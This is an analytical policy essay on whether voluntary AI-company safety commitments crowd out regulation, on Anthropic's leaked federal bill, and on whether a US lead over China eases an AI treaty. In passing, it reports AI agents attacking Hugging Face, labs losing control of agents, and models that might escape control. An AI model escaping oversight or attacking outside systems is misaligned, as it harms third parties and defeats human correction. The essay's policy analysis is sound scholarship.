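The main evidence that voluntary action crowds out regulation comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand strict environmental rules. The researchers first asked people how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again.

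The voluntary programmes differed in depth and breadth. In the packaging example, a deep programme meant containers with 70% recycled content, and a shallow one 30%. Every company in the industry took part in a broad programme, and only half did in a narrow one.

All three groups became less keen on strict regulation after reading about fairly modest programmes. In a plain-language summary, Malhotra (2019) writes that breadth mattered more than depth. The researchers simulated contests between supporters and opponents of regulation, and supporters won 68% of them without voluntary action. A broad but shallow programme cut that to 16%, and a broad and deep one to 4%. A deep programme that only half the companies joined made little difference.

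Those percentages describe simulated contests, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. A small shift in opinion can reverse many close contests.

Malhotra and colleagues became more cautious about the importance of breadth. Their 2017 working paper reported crowding out only when nearly all companies joined. The published article says the effect was strongest when all of them did, which leaves room for some effect from narrower programmes. Malhotra suggests that people may see an industry-wide effort as a true substitute for a law. He concludes that industry-wide greenwashing, meaning environmental promises that are mostly for show, may work.

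### Experiments that found little crowding out

In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found instead that voluntary action by companies can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. They tested how people respond to a proposed law after companies announce that they are adopting the politically contested practice it would require, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. The announcement could lower support by suggesting that the companies have dealt with the problem, or raise it by drawing attention to a problem that needs a law. A later review, apparently describing the same work, says the increase was moderate and clearest among conservatives.

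The two teams asked about different laws, which may explain part of the disagreement. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went much further, such as a packaging ban when companies had offered recycled plastic. Voluntary action may therefore make people more willing to support a law requiring the same practice and less willing to support a stricter one. That would fit what happened in California, where a law requiring companies to publish and follow their own safety frameworks succeeded after a stricter bill had failed. But two bills are far too few to confirm the pattern.

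*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) tested whether real company campaigns reduce public support for regulation. It reports two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 people, using samples designed to be representative of the American population. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on participants' support for laws that would give people a refund for returning bottles.

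The second experiment concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. The researchers chose this subject because few people have firm opinions on it and because Malhotra's team had found its largest crowding-out effect on it. Participants who read about Walmart's voluntary efforts became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about 3 points out of 100. The proposed rules included a complete ban, so this result is evidence that the type of law doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

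The participants' other answers suggest that two effects partly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief that was associated with more support for regulation. They also thought someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support.

Walmart is only one company, so the researchers also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts. They found no crowding out across the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether the information had registered, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and the drop was only marginally significant. This is the most informative of the three teams' results about the size of the effect, because the test combined the condition that should produce the most crowding out with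 the subject where the effect had been largest. It makes a large effect on American voters unlikely. However, Kim and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on activists and officials, who matter more in a field that most voters know little about.

### Boycotts with and without a regulator

Companies also choose when to act voluntarily, and researchers cannot study that choice in an experiment that assigns the companies' behaviour. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models this choice as a contest over time between a company, activists who can boycott it and, in some versions, a government regulator.

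Without an active regulator, activists can only get a change from the company itself. They start a boycott, which takes effort and reduces the company's sales. Each side would like the other to give up first. The company may eventually regulate itself to end the boycott, or do so earlier to prevent one. This private pressure benefits the activists and hurts the company, which would otherwise have carried on as before.

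When the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to forestall a law it dislikes. A regulator who thinks the company may act alone can save the cost of making and enforcing a rule by waiting, so the prospect of self-regulation delays public regulation. The company now gains from being able to regulate itself, and the activists lose because they might otherwise have got the law. In Egorov and Harstad's earlier summary of the model, activists in this situation boycott to make public regulation more likely.

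The same safety pledge can therefore help campaigners when no law is likely and hurt them when one is close. In the model, the company wants as little regulation as possible, which is not true of every company. Dana and Nadler cite an argument by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò that a firm may exceed legal requirements to trigger tougher rules, because those rules would cost its rivals more.

### When a lower chance of a law is worth accepting

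An invented example shows how much crowding out safety work can cause and still be worthwhile. Suppose that without safety work in the labs, a law has a 50% chance of passing. Count the benefit of that law as 1.0, so the expected benefit is 0.5. Lab work then reduces the chance to 35%, but it also gives legislators tested methods, which make the law worth 1.2. If no law passes, the companies' voluntary practice is worth some amount, v. The expected benefit with lab work is:

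0.35 × 1.2 + 0.65 × v = 0.42 + 0.65v

This exceeds 0.5 only if v is more than about 0.12, which means voluntary practice must achieve about an eighth of what the original law would have achieved over the whole period it would have covered. A practice worth 0.4 while companies keep it up would have to last for about 31% of that period. Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause less than two and a half years after making it, so a company's current practice is a poor guide to v.

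The answer also depends heavily on how much crowding out occurs and whether the law improves:

| Case | Chance of a law with lab work | Worth of the law | v must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight crowding out | 48% | 1.2 | Lab work helps even if v is 0 |
| The example above | 35% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Same crowding out, but no better law | 35% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Severe crowding out | 12% | 1.2 | 0.40 |

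The severe case cuts the chance of a law by the same proportion as a broad but shallow programme did in Malhotra's simulations. The slight case is closer to what Kim and colleagues found, though a 2-point fall in average support may not lower the chance of a law by 2 points.

Lab work can help overall and still make campaigning for a law less valuable. Suppose no law passes without a campaign. In the main example, the campaign is worth 0.5 without lab work. With lab work it adds 0.42 + 0.65v − v, or 0.42 − 0.35v, which is below 0.5 for any value of v. The two strategies are then substitutes, and if v is below 0.12, lab work obstructs the campaign. In the slight case they are complements if v is below about 0.16. Above that, a law adds less because voluntary practice is already good, but this is not a reason to want worse practice.

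### What officials and companies have done

If crowding out were strong in AI, officials would be rejecting laws because companies were already handling the problem. The best-documented refusals were made for other reasons. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright law and a shortage of data centres already prevented superintelligence. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) attributes the lack of legislation in Washington largely to Republicans following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

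In SB 53, California's legislators treated gaps in companies' voluntary reporting as a reason to make reporting compulsory. This is good evidence that a voluntary practice need not prevent a law requiring it. It is weaker evidence about whether voluntary work prevents stricter laws, an effect that would be hard to detect because officials who quietly decide not to introduce a bill leave no record of their reasons.

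Some companies have asked for binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal* (Sunil, 2026). OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025 but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

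Both effects that Kim and colleagues identified could apply to such an essay. Readers learn that at least one company would accept regulation, which makes a law seem more feasible, and that the company has begun fixing the problem, which makes a law seem less urgent. Voluntary safety work may not make Amodei more persuasive, either. In the Coca-Cola experiment, people who read about the company's pledges thought it more moral and credible, but its stance for or against a law influenced them no more than before. Kim and colleagues note that their experiments cannot show whether voluntary work gives a company more credibility with the regulators it lobbies.

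Egorov and Harstad's model suggests that the timing of voluntary steps matters. Congress has so far barely regulated AI, so campaigners had reason to welcome any promise a company would make. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and say they want to act. If a federal law becomes likely, the model predicts that companies will take more voluntary measures to forestall it, and campaigners should be warier of those measures.

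The model covers companies that only want to avoid a law, so it does not fit a company that regulates itself and also lobbies for one. The details of the law such a company asks for are better evidence of its aims than its general support for regulation.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The main alternative was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates that an earlier version of it would have overridden state laws for three years. Even then, a safety group complained that the bill did too little about advanced AI.

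Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

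The draft would require the court to decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. Hashim adds that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Both federal bills would override the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier AI, while leaving states free to protect children. Only Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this bill would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now. A federal law can therefore weaken regulation by invalidating stricter state laws, even if nobody's opinion changes.

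The draft required outside evaluators to check the companies' models, but the evaluators would need no licence and the companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft also overrode state laws, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

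Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within four days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his answer at length. Cimino said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in the form of a bill, and that it left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like. On the main criticisms he gave some ground:

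| Part of the draft | Cimino's answer |
|---|---|
| Override of state laws | Anthropic will rewrite it, to make clear that states keep a role in standards for evaluators and in a lab's capacity to shut down a model |
| Court order to block a model | Courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse, but one that still lets the government use the power when needed |
| Thresholds of death and damage | The numbers come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |

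Cimino compared the blocking power to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those involve ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He would let the government block a model first and argue in court afterwards. He thinks the government already did this to Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. That history gives Anthropic a reasonable motive for wanting a court involved. It also gives the company a private interest in making models hard to block, which Hashim thinks shaped the bill.

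The thresholds show how a modest law can weaken a later one even if public opinion doesn't change. California chose its figures in 2025 for a law about disclosure and reporting. Anthropic then copied them into a draft where they would limit the power to stop a model. The attack on Hugging Face had already fallen short of the California threshold, so the limits had been tested by October.

Anthropic asked for more than the FRONTIER Act did in some respects. Hashim says its draft has better provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and AI that automates AI research, but he considers the draft much weaker overall. He thinks the timing made this worse, because Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill before a summer of rogue AI incidents made stricter rules easier to propose.

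Anthropic has long argued that policymakers in Washington listen to it because it is a leading AI company, and that it can use this access to press for adequate rules. The leaked draft suggests a danger in that strategy. If the company with the strongest reputation for safety asks for a weak law, legislators may reasonably assume that anything stricter is extreme. No public evidence shows that the draft led anyone in Congress to weaken another bill, and it was public for only a few days before Anthropic promised changes. The critics seem to have obtained those changes, so outside pressure improved what the company asked for in private, but only because someone leaked the text.

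In early December Amodei went further than Cimino had. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces his reply to a critic. He conceded that the override had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a finished bill. He said the company would support internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and the power to delay or block unsafe models. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

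That last promise may be hard to keep. Cimino explained in October that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not restrict the states, and a federal minimum offers them little. If Anthropic has to choose between a weaker law and no law, its choice will be better evidence of its priorities than either statement.

### Whether AI pledges are broad enough to crowd out a law

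Most leading Western developers signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, though China's DeepSeek did not. The commitments were unenforceable and let each company set its own thresholds, so they resemble the broad but shallow programme that was so effective at reducing demand for regulation in Malhotra's experiments.

A single company that does much more than its rivals is closer to the deep but narrow programme, which had little effect. If the experiments carry over to AI, persuading one lab to adopt expensive safeguards is unlikely to crowd out regulation. The risk is greater if every lab is persuaded to sign a vague pledge.

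But the experiments measured how people reacted when researchers told them about companies' efforts. In the attempt to replicate Malhotra's result, even a small effect appeared only among people who had taken the information in. Most voters have probably never heard of the Seoul commitments, so they can't be reassured by them. Officials who work on AI have heard of them, so any crowding out is more likely to happen among those officials.

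There is little sign that the Seoul pledges stopped governments from legislating. California's legislature passed SB 1047 a few months later, and a later California law, New York's law and the European code followed. The pledges may still have made some of these rules milder, since the American laws, like the Seoul text, let companies set the thresholds.

A pledge also reassures people only while they believe companies are keeping it. Google's delay in reporting its safety tests and OpenAI's loss of control over its agents gave officials reasons for doubt, and an observer quoted by Stanton thinks voters in the November 2026 elections showed that they were unhappy about AI. As a remedy, Malhotra proposes that independent bodies audit companies' voluntary efforts and publish their findings. An audit that exposes an empty promise could restore support for a law, but a favourable one might reduce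 it further. If an AI company kept its promises, favourable audits would also be evidence that voluntary practice had some value.

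## Whether a technological lead makes an AI treaty easier to reach

American law cannot bind a laboratory in China, so a slowdown that covers every leading developer needs an agreement between the two governments. Some people who expect AI to be dangerous think the United States should get well ahead of China before asking for one. They think a lead and a treaty effort each make the other more valuable. Their critics answer that trying to win is the main obstacle to a treaty.

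### Bargaining from ahead

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out one version of the strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep key resources from its rivals. Backed by its military superiority, it would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would do better to take the same terms than to keep competing. The coalition's lead would be in "powerful AI", which Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

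Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that only American leadership offers a realistic path to a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence. He thought a treaty between close rivals would be unstable because either could break it and win within months. He therefore proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win. China would then know it had no better option. In return for accepting limits, it would receive the peaceful benefits of AI and a promise of non-interference.

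Anthropic has since restated the argument more mildly. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and evasion of chip export controls. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

A lead could help in several ways. It can act as a threat, because the rival does worse if talks fail. The leader can trade it away for a concession. It can give the leader slack to slow down without falling behind, which reduces the danger even without a treaty. It can also convince the rival that racing is hopeless. A government cannot use the same lead in all these ways, because once it has traded the lead away, it has no slack left. The threat also works only if the rival believes the leader would keep racing, whereas slack is useful only if the leader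 would slow down.

### A bargaining model

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a lead could make a treaty possible. Two countries are racing. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and the race carries a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35 to each. A treaty avoids the disaster and lets them share the full 100. Each will accept any share above 35, which leaves 30 points to bargain over. The splits both would accept make up the bargaining range, meaning the agreements that every party prefers to no agreement.

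If one country has an 80% chance of winning and both know it, racing is worth 56 to the leader and 14 to the follower. The range of deals both would accept is still 30 points wide. The follower will settle for less than before, but the leader demands more by the same amount, so the lead changes what each country gets but not whether a deal exists.

A deal can disappear when the two sides disagree about the odds. If one believes it has a 90% chance and the other believes it has 60%, they demand at least 63 and 42. That makes 105, more than there is to share. In general, if d is the chance of disaster and p and q are the two sides' estimates of their own chances, a deal exists only if

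(1 − d) × (p + q) < 1

With d at 30%, the two estimates can add up to almost 143% before a deal becomes impossible.

| Situation | Racing is worth, to the leader | To the follower | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| 80% and 20%, and both agree | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| Leader believes 90%, follower believes 60% | 63 | 42 | None (−5) |
| Leader believes 90%, follower accepts 20% | 63 | 14 | 23 |
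| 80% and 20%, and the leader's care cuts the risk to 15% | 68 | 17 | 15 |

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is costly, there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They can fail to reach it because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate. A lead therefore helps when it is visible and both sides agree on its size. If the follower in the third row comes to accept that its chance is only 20%, a deal becomes possible even though the leader is still overconfident.

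This supports Aschenbrenner's idea of waiting until the outcome is clear, but an AI lead is hard to show. Companies keep their strongest models unreleased for a time and keep the methods behind them secret. A rival can test the released models but must guess at the rest. If the Americans say they are far ahead, the Chinese have no reason to believe them, because the Americans would say so whether or not it was true.

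Evidence of danger can also make a deal possible, even without a lead. Suppose both sides in the third row still overestimate their chances of winning but come to believe the risk of disaster is 35%. They would then settle for 58.5 and 39, a total of 97.5, which is just low enough for a deal. Safety researchers who document how models escape control could therefore help diplomats whichever country is ahead.

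The last row shows that if the leader uses its slack to take more care, both the risk and the value of a treaty fall, so the lead and the treaty are partly substitutes. The range of possible deals also narrows, and the burden of inspections can more easily eliminate it. If inspections lower the two sides' combined payoff by 20 points, a deal exists when the risk is 30% but not when it is 15%. This is no reason to refuse the slack, since the purpose is to lower risk, but supporters of a lead cannot simply add the benefit of a safer race to the benefit of a likelier treaty.

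The model also assumes that the countries can divide the prize. They can share revenue or medical discoveries, but not military dominance. A share of the profits from AI would not protect a country from a rival that could disarm it. If the winner would gain that kind of power, the follower may refuse any terms that leave the leader ahead.

### Leads that shrink and promises nobody can check

Fearon's second reason why bargaining fails is that a country growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's terms later. Suppose the follower will draw level in two years. It could then demand at least 35, so the leader can count on keeping at most 65. A leader with an 80% chance of winning values racing at 56 and might still sign. A leader with a 95% chance values racing at 66.5 and would do better to race at once, if it could finish before the follower caught up. A treaty is therefore hardest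 to reach when the lead is very large but about to vanish.

The country that is behind has its own reason to delay a treaty, because terms agreed now would reflect its current weakness. This matters for AI, where Anthropic complains that Chinese developers are close behind the frontier. A lead of some months could disappear during negotiations.

A treaty also has to deter cheating. In the 80% case, suppose the two countries split the gain from a deal equally, which leaves the leader with 71 and the follower with 29. Suppose also that a country that cheats undetected is certain to win the race, still with a 30% risk of disaster, and that detection restarts the original race. If inspectors miss 40% of cheating, the follower can expect 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 14 = 36.4 from cheating, more than the 29 it gets by complying. Inspectors would have to catch about 73% of attempts to deter it. If the leader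 accepted 62 and left the follower 38, a detection rate of about 57% would deter both countries, the same rate that two equal countries would need. A leader that insists on 71 therefore needs better inspections, because the worse terms give the follower a stronger reason to cheat.

A technological lead may make a country less willing to accept the inspections that an AI treaty requires, because it has more technical secrets to lose. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country under inspection. They found that this trade-off had undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. In AI, an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is computing may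 also learn how the owner trains its models.

### Missile defence and the missiles in Europe

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the usual example of trading away an advantage. When President Johnson proposed limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected them, arguing that defences save lives. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow, but American interceptors and radars were more advanced. In June 1968 the US Senate backed money for deployment, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits. President Nixon later told Congress that his negotiators needed the Safeguard defence system as a bargaining chip. Safeguard had survived one Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. The treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each.

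Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, credited Safeguard with bringing the Soviets to terms. The timing fits, but three days is very little time for a US vote to change Soviet policy. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives much of the credit to Soviet scientists. Through contacts with American colleagues, they had come to believe that defences would only provoke the other side into building more missiles, and they persuaded their leaders of this. James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) puts more weight on Congress, whose growing opposition to missile defence gave Nixon good reason to trade the programme while he still could.

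These explanations are compatible. Safeguard gave the Americans something to offer, and the scientists' argument gave both governments reason to think they would lose little by giving up defences. Without that reason, the American lead would have been harder to trade. An AI treaty faces this difficulty because the governments that would negotiate it regard the technology as enormously valuable.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is better evidence that a threat to deploy weapons makes a treaty easier to reach than that a lead does. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was ahead in these weapons, having begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit western Europe. NATO's "dual-track" decision of December 1979 combined an offer to negotiate with a plan to deploy 572 American missiles from 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived.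 Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

Supporters of the deployment argue that Moscow would never have scrapped its missiles without American ones to trade for them. That is plausible, since the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many. But Gorbachev's two predecessors faced the same deployment and did not agree to a treaty. Many historians therefore emphasise the change of leader and Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. Lawrence Wittner, in his history of the anti-nuclear movement, also credits the mass protests of the early 1980s, which demanded no missiles on either side, much like the treaty's eventual terms.

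The missiles and Gorbachev were probably both necessary. If so, the threat achieved nothing until a willing leader arrived. In the meantime, it helped worsen relations, which were so bad by November 1983 that a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet officials, although historians disagree about how close the two sides came to a real crisis.

### The atomic monopoly and multiple warheads

The United States had its largest nuclear lead in 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspectors would enter every country, and no government could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy the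 weapons before inspections began. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have succeeded. Larry Gerber argued in 1982 that the plan served American interests too closely for Moscow to accept, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the Americans kept their monopoly. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives reasons to doubt that any offer would have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and he believed the Americans would use their monopoly to intimidate him.

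On either account, a visible and undisputed lead did not produce a treaty. Aschenbrenner could reply that his plan requires the rival to believe it will lose for good, while in 1946 Stalin had good reason to think he needed only a few years to catch up. The reply is fair, but the condition is hard to meet, because an American president would have to persuade China that its laboratories could not catch up before the race was over.

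Another danger is that the leader will want to keep the technology it could trade away, as the history of multiple-warhead missiles shows. The United States first tested missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets, known as MIRVs, in August 1968. The Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973. During the talks that led to the SALT I agreements, each side made an offer on MIRVs that the other was almost certain to refuse. The Americans proposed a ban with inspections on Soviet soil, while the Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have left them free to test. The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers but not warheads.

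Within a few years the Soviet Union was putting multiple warheads on its larger missiles, and American planners feared an attack on their own silos. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, considered the failure to ban MIRVs a missed opportunity. Others doubt that the Soviet Union would have agreed to a ban, because it would have frozen the country in second place. John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) argues that Nixon and Kissinger used the talks to slow the Soviet build-up in numbers while protecting American advantages in technology. If he is right, the American lead gave them a reason to leave MIRVs out of the agreement.

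Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Data centres raise much the same problem, because a satellite photo of the building doesn't show which program is running in it.

Four famous cases cannot show how often a technological lead produces a treaty. They do count against the simple claim that a larger lead makes a treaty more likely, because the United States was furthest ahead in 1946 and got no treaty. A serious limit on frontier AI might also require the leader to give up its lead, a difficulty these cases did not involve. Both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons under every treaty they signed, so neither had to rely on the treaty for its survival.

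### Trump and Xi on "super intelligence"

President Trump and President Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026. In May they discussed limits on AI in Beijing but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By September AI had become more urgent and was at the top of the agenda, which the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes to concern about catastrophic risks. In the model's terms, the two governments seem to have entered talks because they raised their estimates of the danger, which can happen without either side having a lead.

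At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

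Trump's and Xi's public positions remained far apart. Trump argued for unrestricted development to keep the American lead, while Xi said AI should always be under human control and China criticised American restrictions on chips, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

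The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on press pool reports. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı instead reported that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because a president who objects only to global institutions could still sign a deal with China. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. According to China's account of their meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

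The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the most concrete result, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

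So far the two governments have agreed only on measures that cost neither of them anything in the race:

| Subject | What the two sides have agreed or plan | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | A direct channel for alerts | Any public account of who staffs it or what follows an alert |
| Testing before release | An exchange of best practices | A shared standard, or a duty to test |
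| Military decisions | Human involvement | Any public means of checking |
| Training of stronger models | Nothing | A limit of any kind |

The gap in the first row comes from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even modest steps may be useful, since a working alert channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack. But these steps do not test the claim that a technological lead makes limits easier to negotiate, because neither country has had to give anything up yet.

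American policy so far looks more like the MIRV case than the ABM Treaty. Trump has cited the American lead as a reason to refuse limits, and no official has publicly offered to trade it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A negotiator could later offer to relax those rules, so the United States may still use its lead to bargain.

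China does not seem to think that racing is hopeless. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may legally buy, because China was trying to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If Beijing agreed, it would probably buy more H200s. The two governments may therefore disagree about their chances, and in the model such disagreement rules out a deal. Xi's calls for shared rules are hard to interpret, because a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the country ahead, whether or not it is worried about safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

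### Whether seeking a lead hardens the rival

Critics of the strategy think that pursuing a lead changes the rival's behaviour before the rival receives any offer. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AI that surpasses humans, so the country that builds it first wins nothing. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, also doubts that such systems can be controlled and concludes that cooperation would serve the United States better.

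If they are right about control, the 30% risk in the model is far too low. At a 70% risk, racing is worth 24 points to a leader with an 80% chance of winning and 6 to the follower, which leaves 70 points to bargain over. Two governments that believed this would have strong reason to make a deal at once, whether or not one of them was ahead. The disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei is therefore largely about how dangerous the race is, and only partly about diplomacy.

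*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing superintelligence as a contest for national survival helps bring that contest about. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why governments in the twentieth century did so little to eliminate threats to all of humanity. Sears found that the language of national security repeatedly prevailed over the language of common danger. Officials who accept the national security framing turn to military measures, and their rivals respond with military measures of their own.

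A push for a technological lead could make a treaty more likely and still raise the overall risk of disaster, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that without the push there is a 20% chance of a treaty, and a 30% risk of disaster if there is no treaty. Assuming a treaty removes the danger, the overall risk is 24%. Now suppose the push raises the chance of a treaty to 30% but makes both countries hurry, so that the risk without a treaty is 40%. The overall risk rises to 28%. To keep it at 24%, the push would have to double the chance of a treaty, from 20% to 40%.

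Nobody has measured whether a technological lead makes an AI treaty easier or harder to reach. Some Chinese commentary suggests that talk of a lead makes safety proposals less credible. Anthropic has discussed a verified pause in which leading labs in several countries would stop together. An analysis published by Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes those conditions correctly but treats the idea as part of a wider strategy that includes defence work and cybersecurity. A separate Fudan article examines the commercial interests behind Amodei's policy proposals. Two articles from one university do not represent the Chinese government, and Chinese analysts might have been just as suspicious of any American company. Still, Anthropic also wants to lock in a two-year American lead, which is an understandable reason for Chinese readers to doubt its proposal for a joint pause.

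China's drive to build its own chips is weaker evidence than it looks, because Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before the United States restricted sales of AI chips in 2022. The export controls have surely made that goal more urgent.

How a country gets ahead probably matters too. Better research at home takes nothing from the rival, while export controls hold the rival back and give Beijing direct evidence that Washington intends to keep it behind. Amodei's coalition would do both. One critic of Anthropic's strategy asked what the leader would do if it raced ahead and then found that it could not safely go further. Coordination might be harder then than it is now. The leader would have stronger evidence of danger, which would help, but it would be presenting that evidence to a government it had spent years trying to defeat.

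### Tools for checking an agreement

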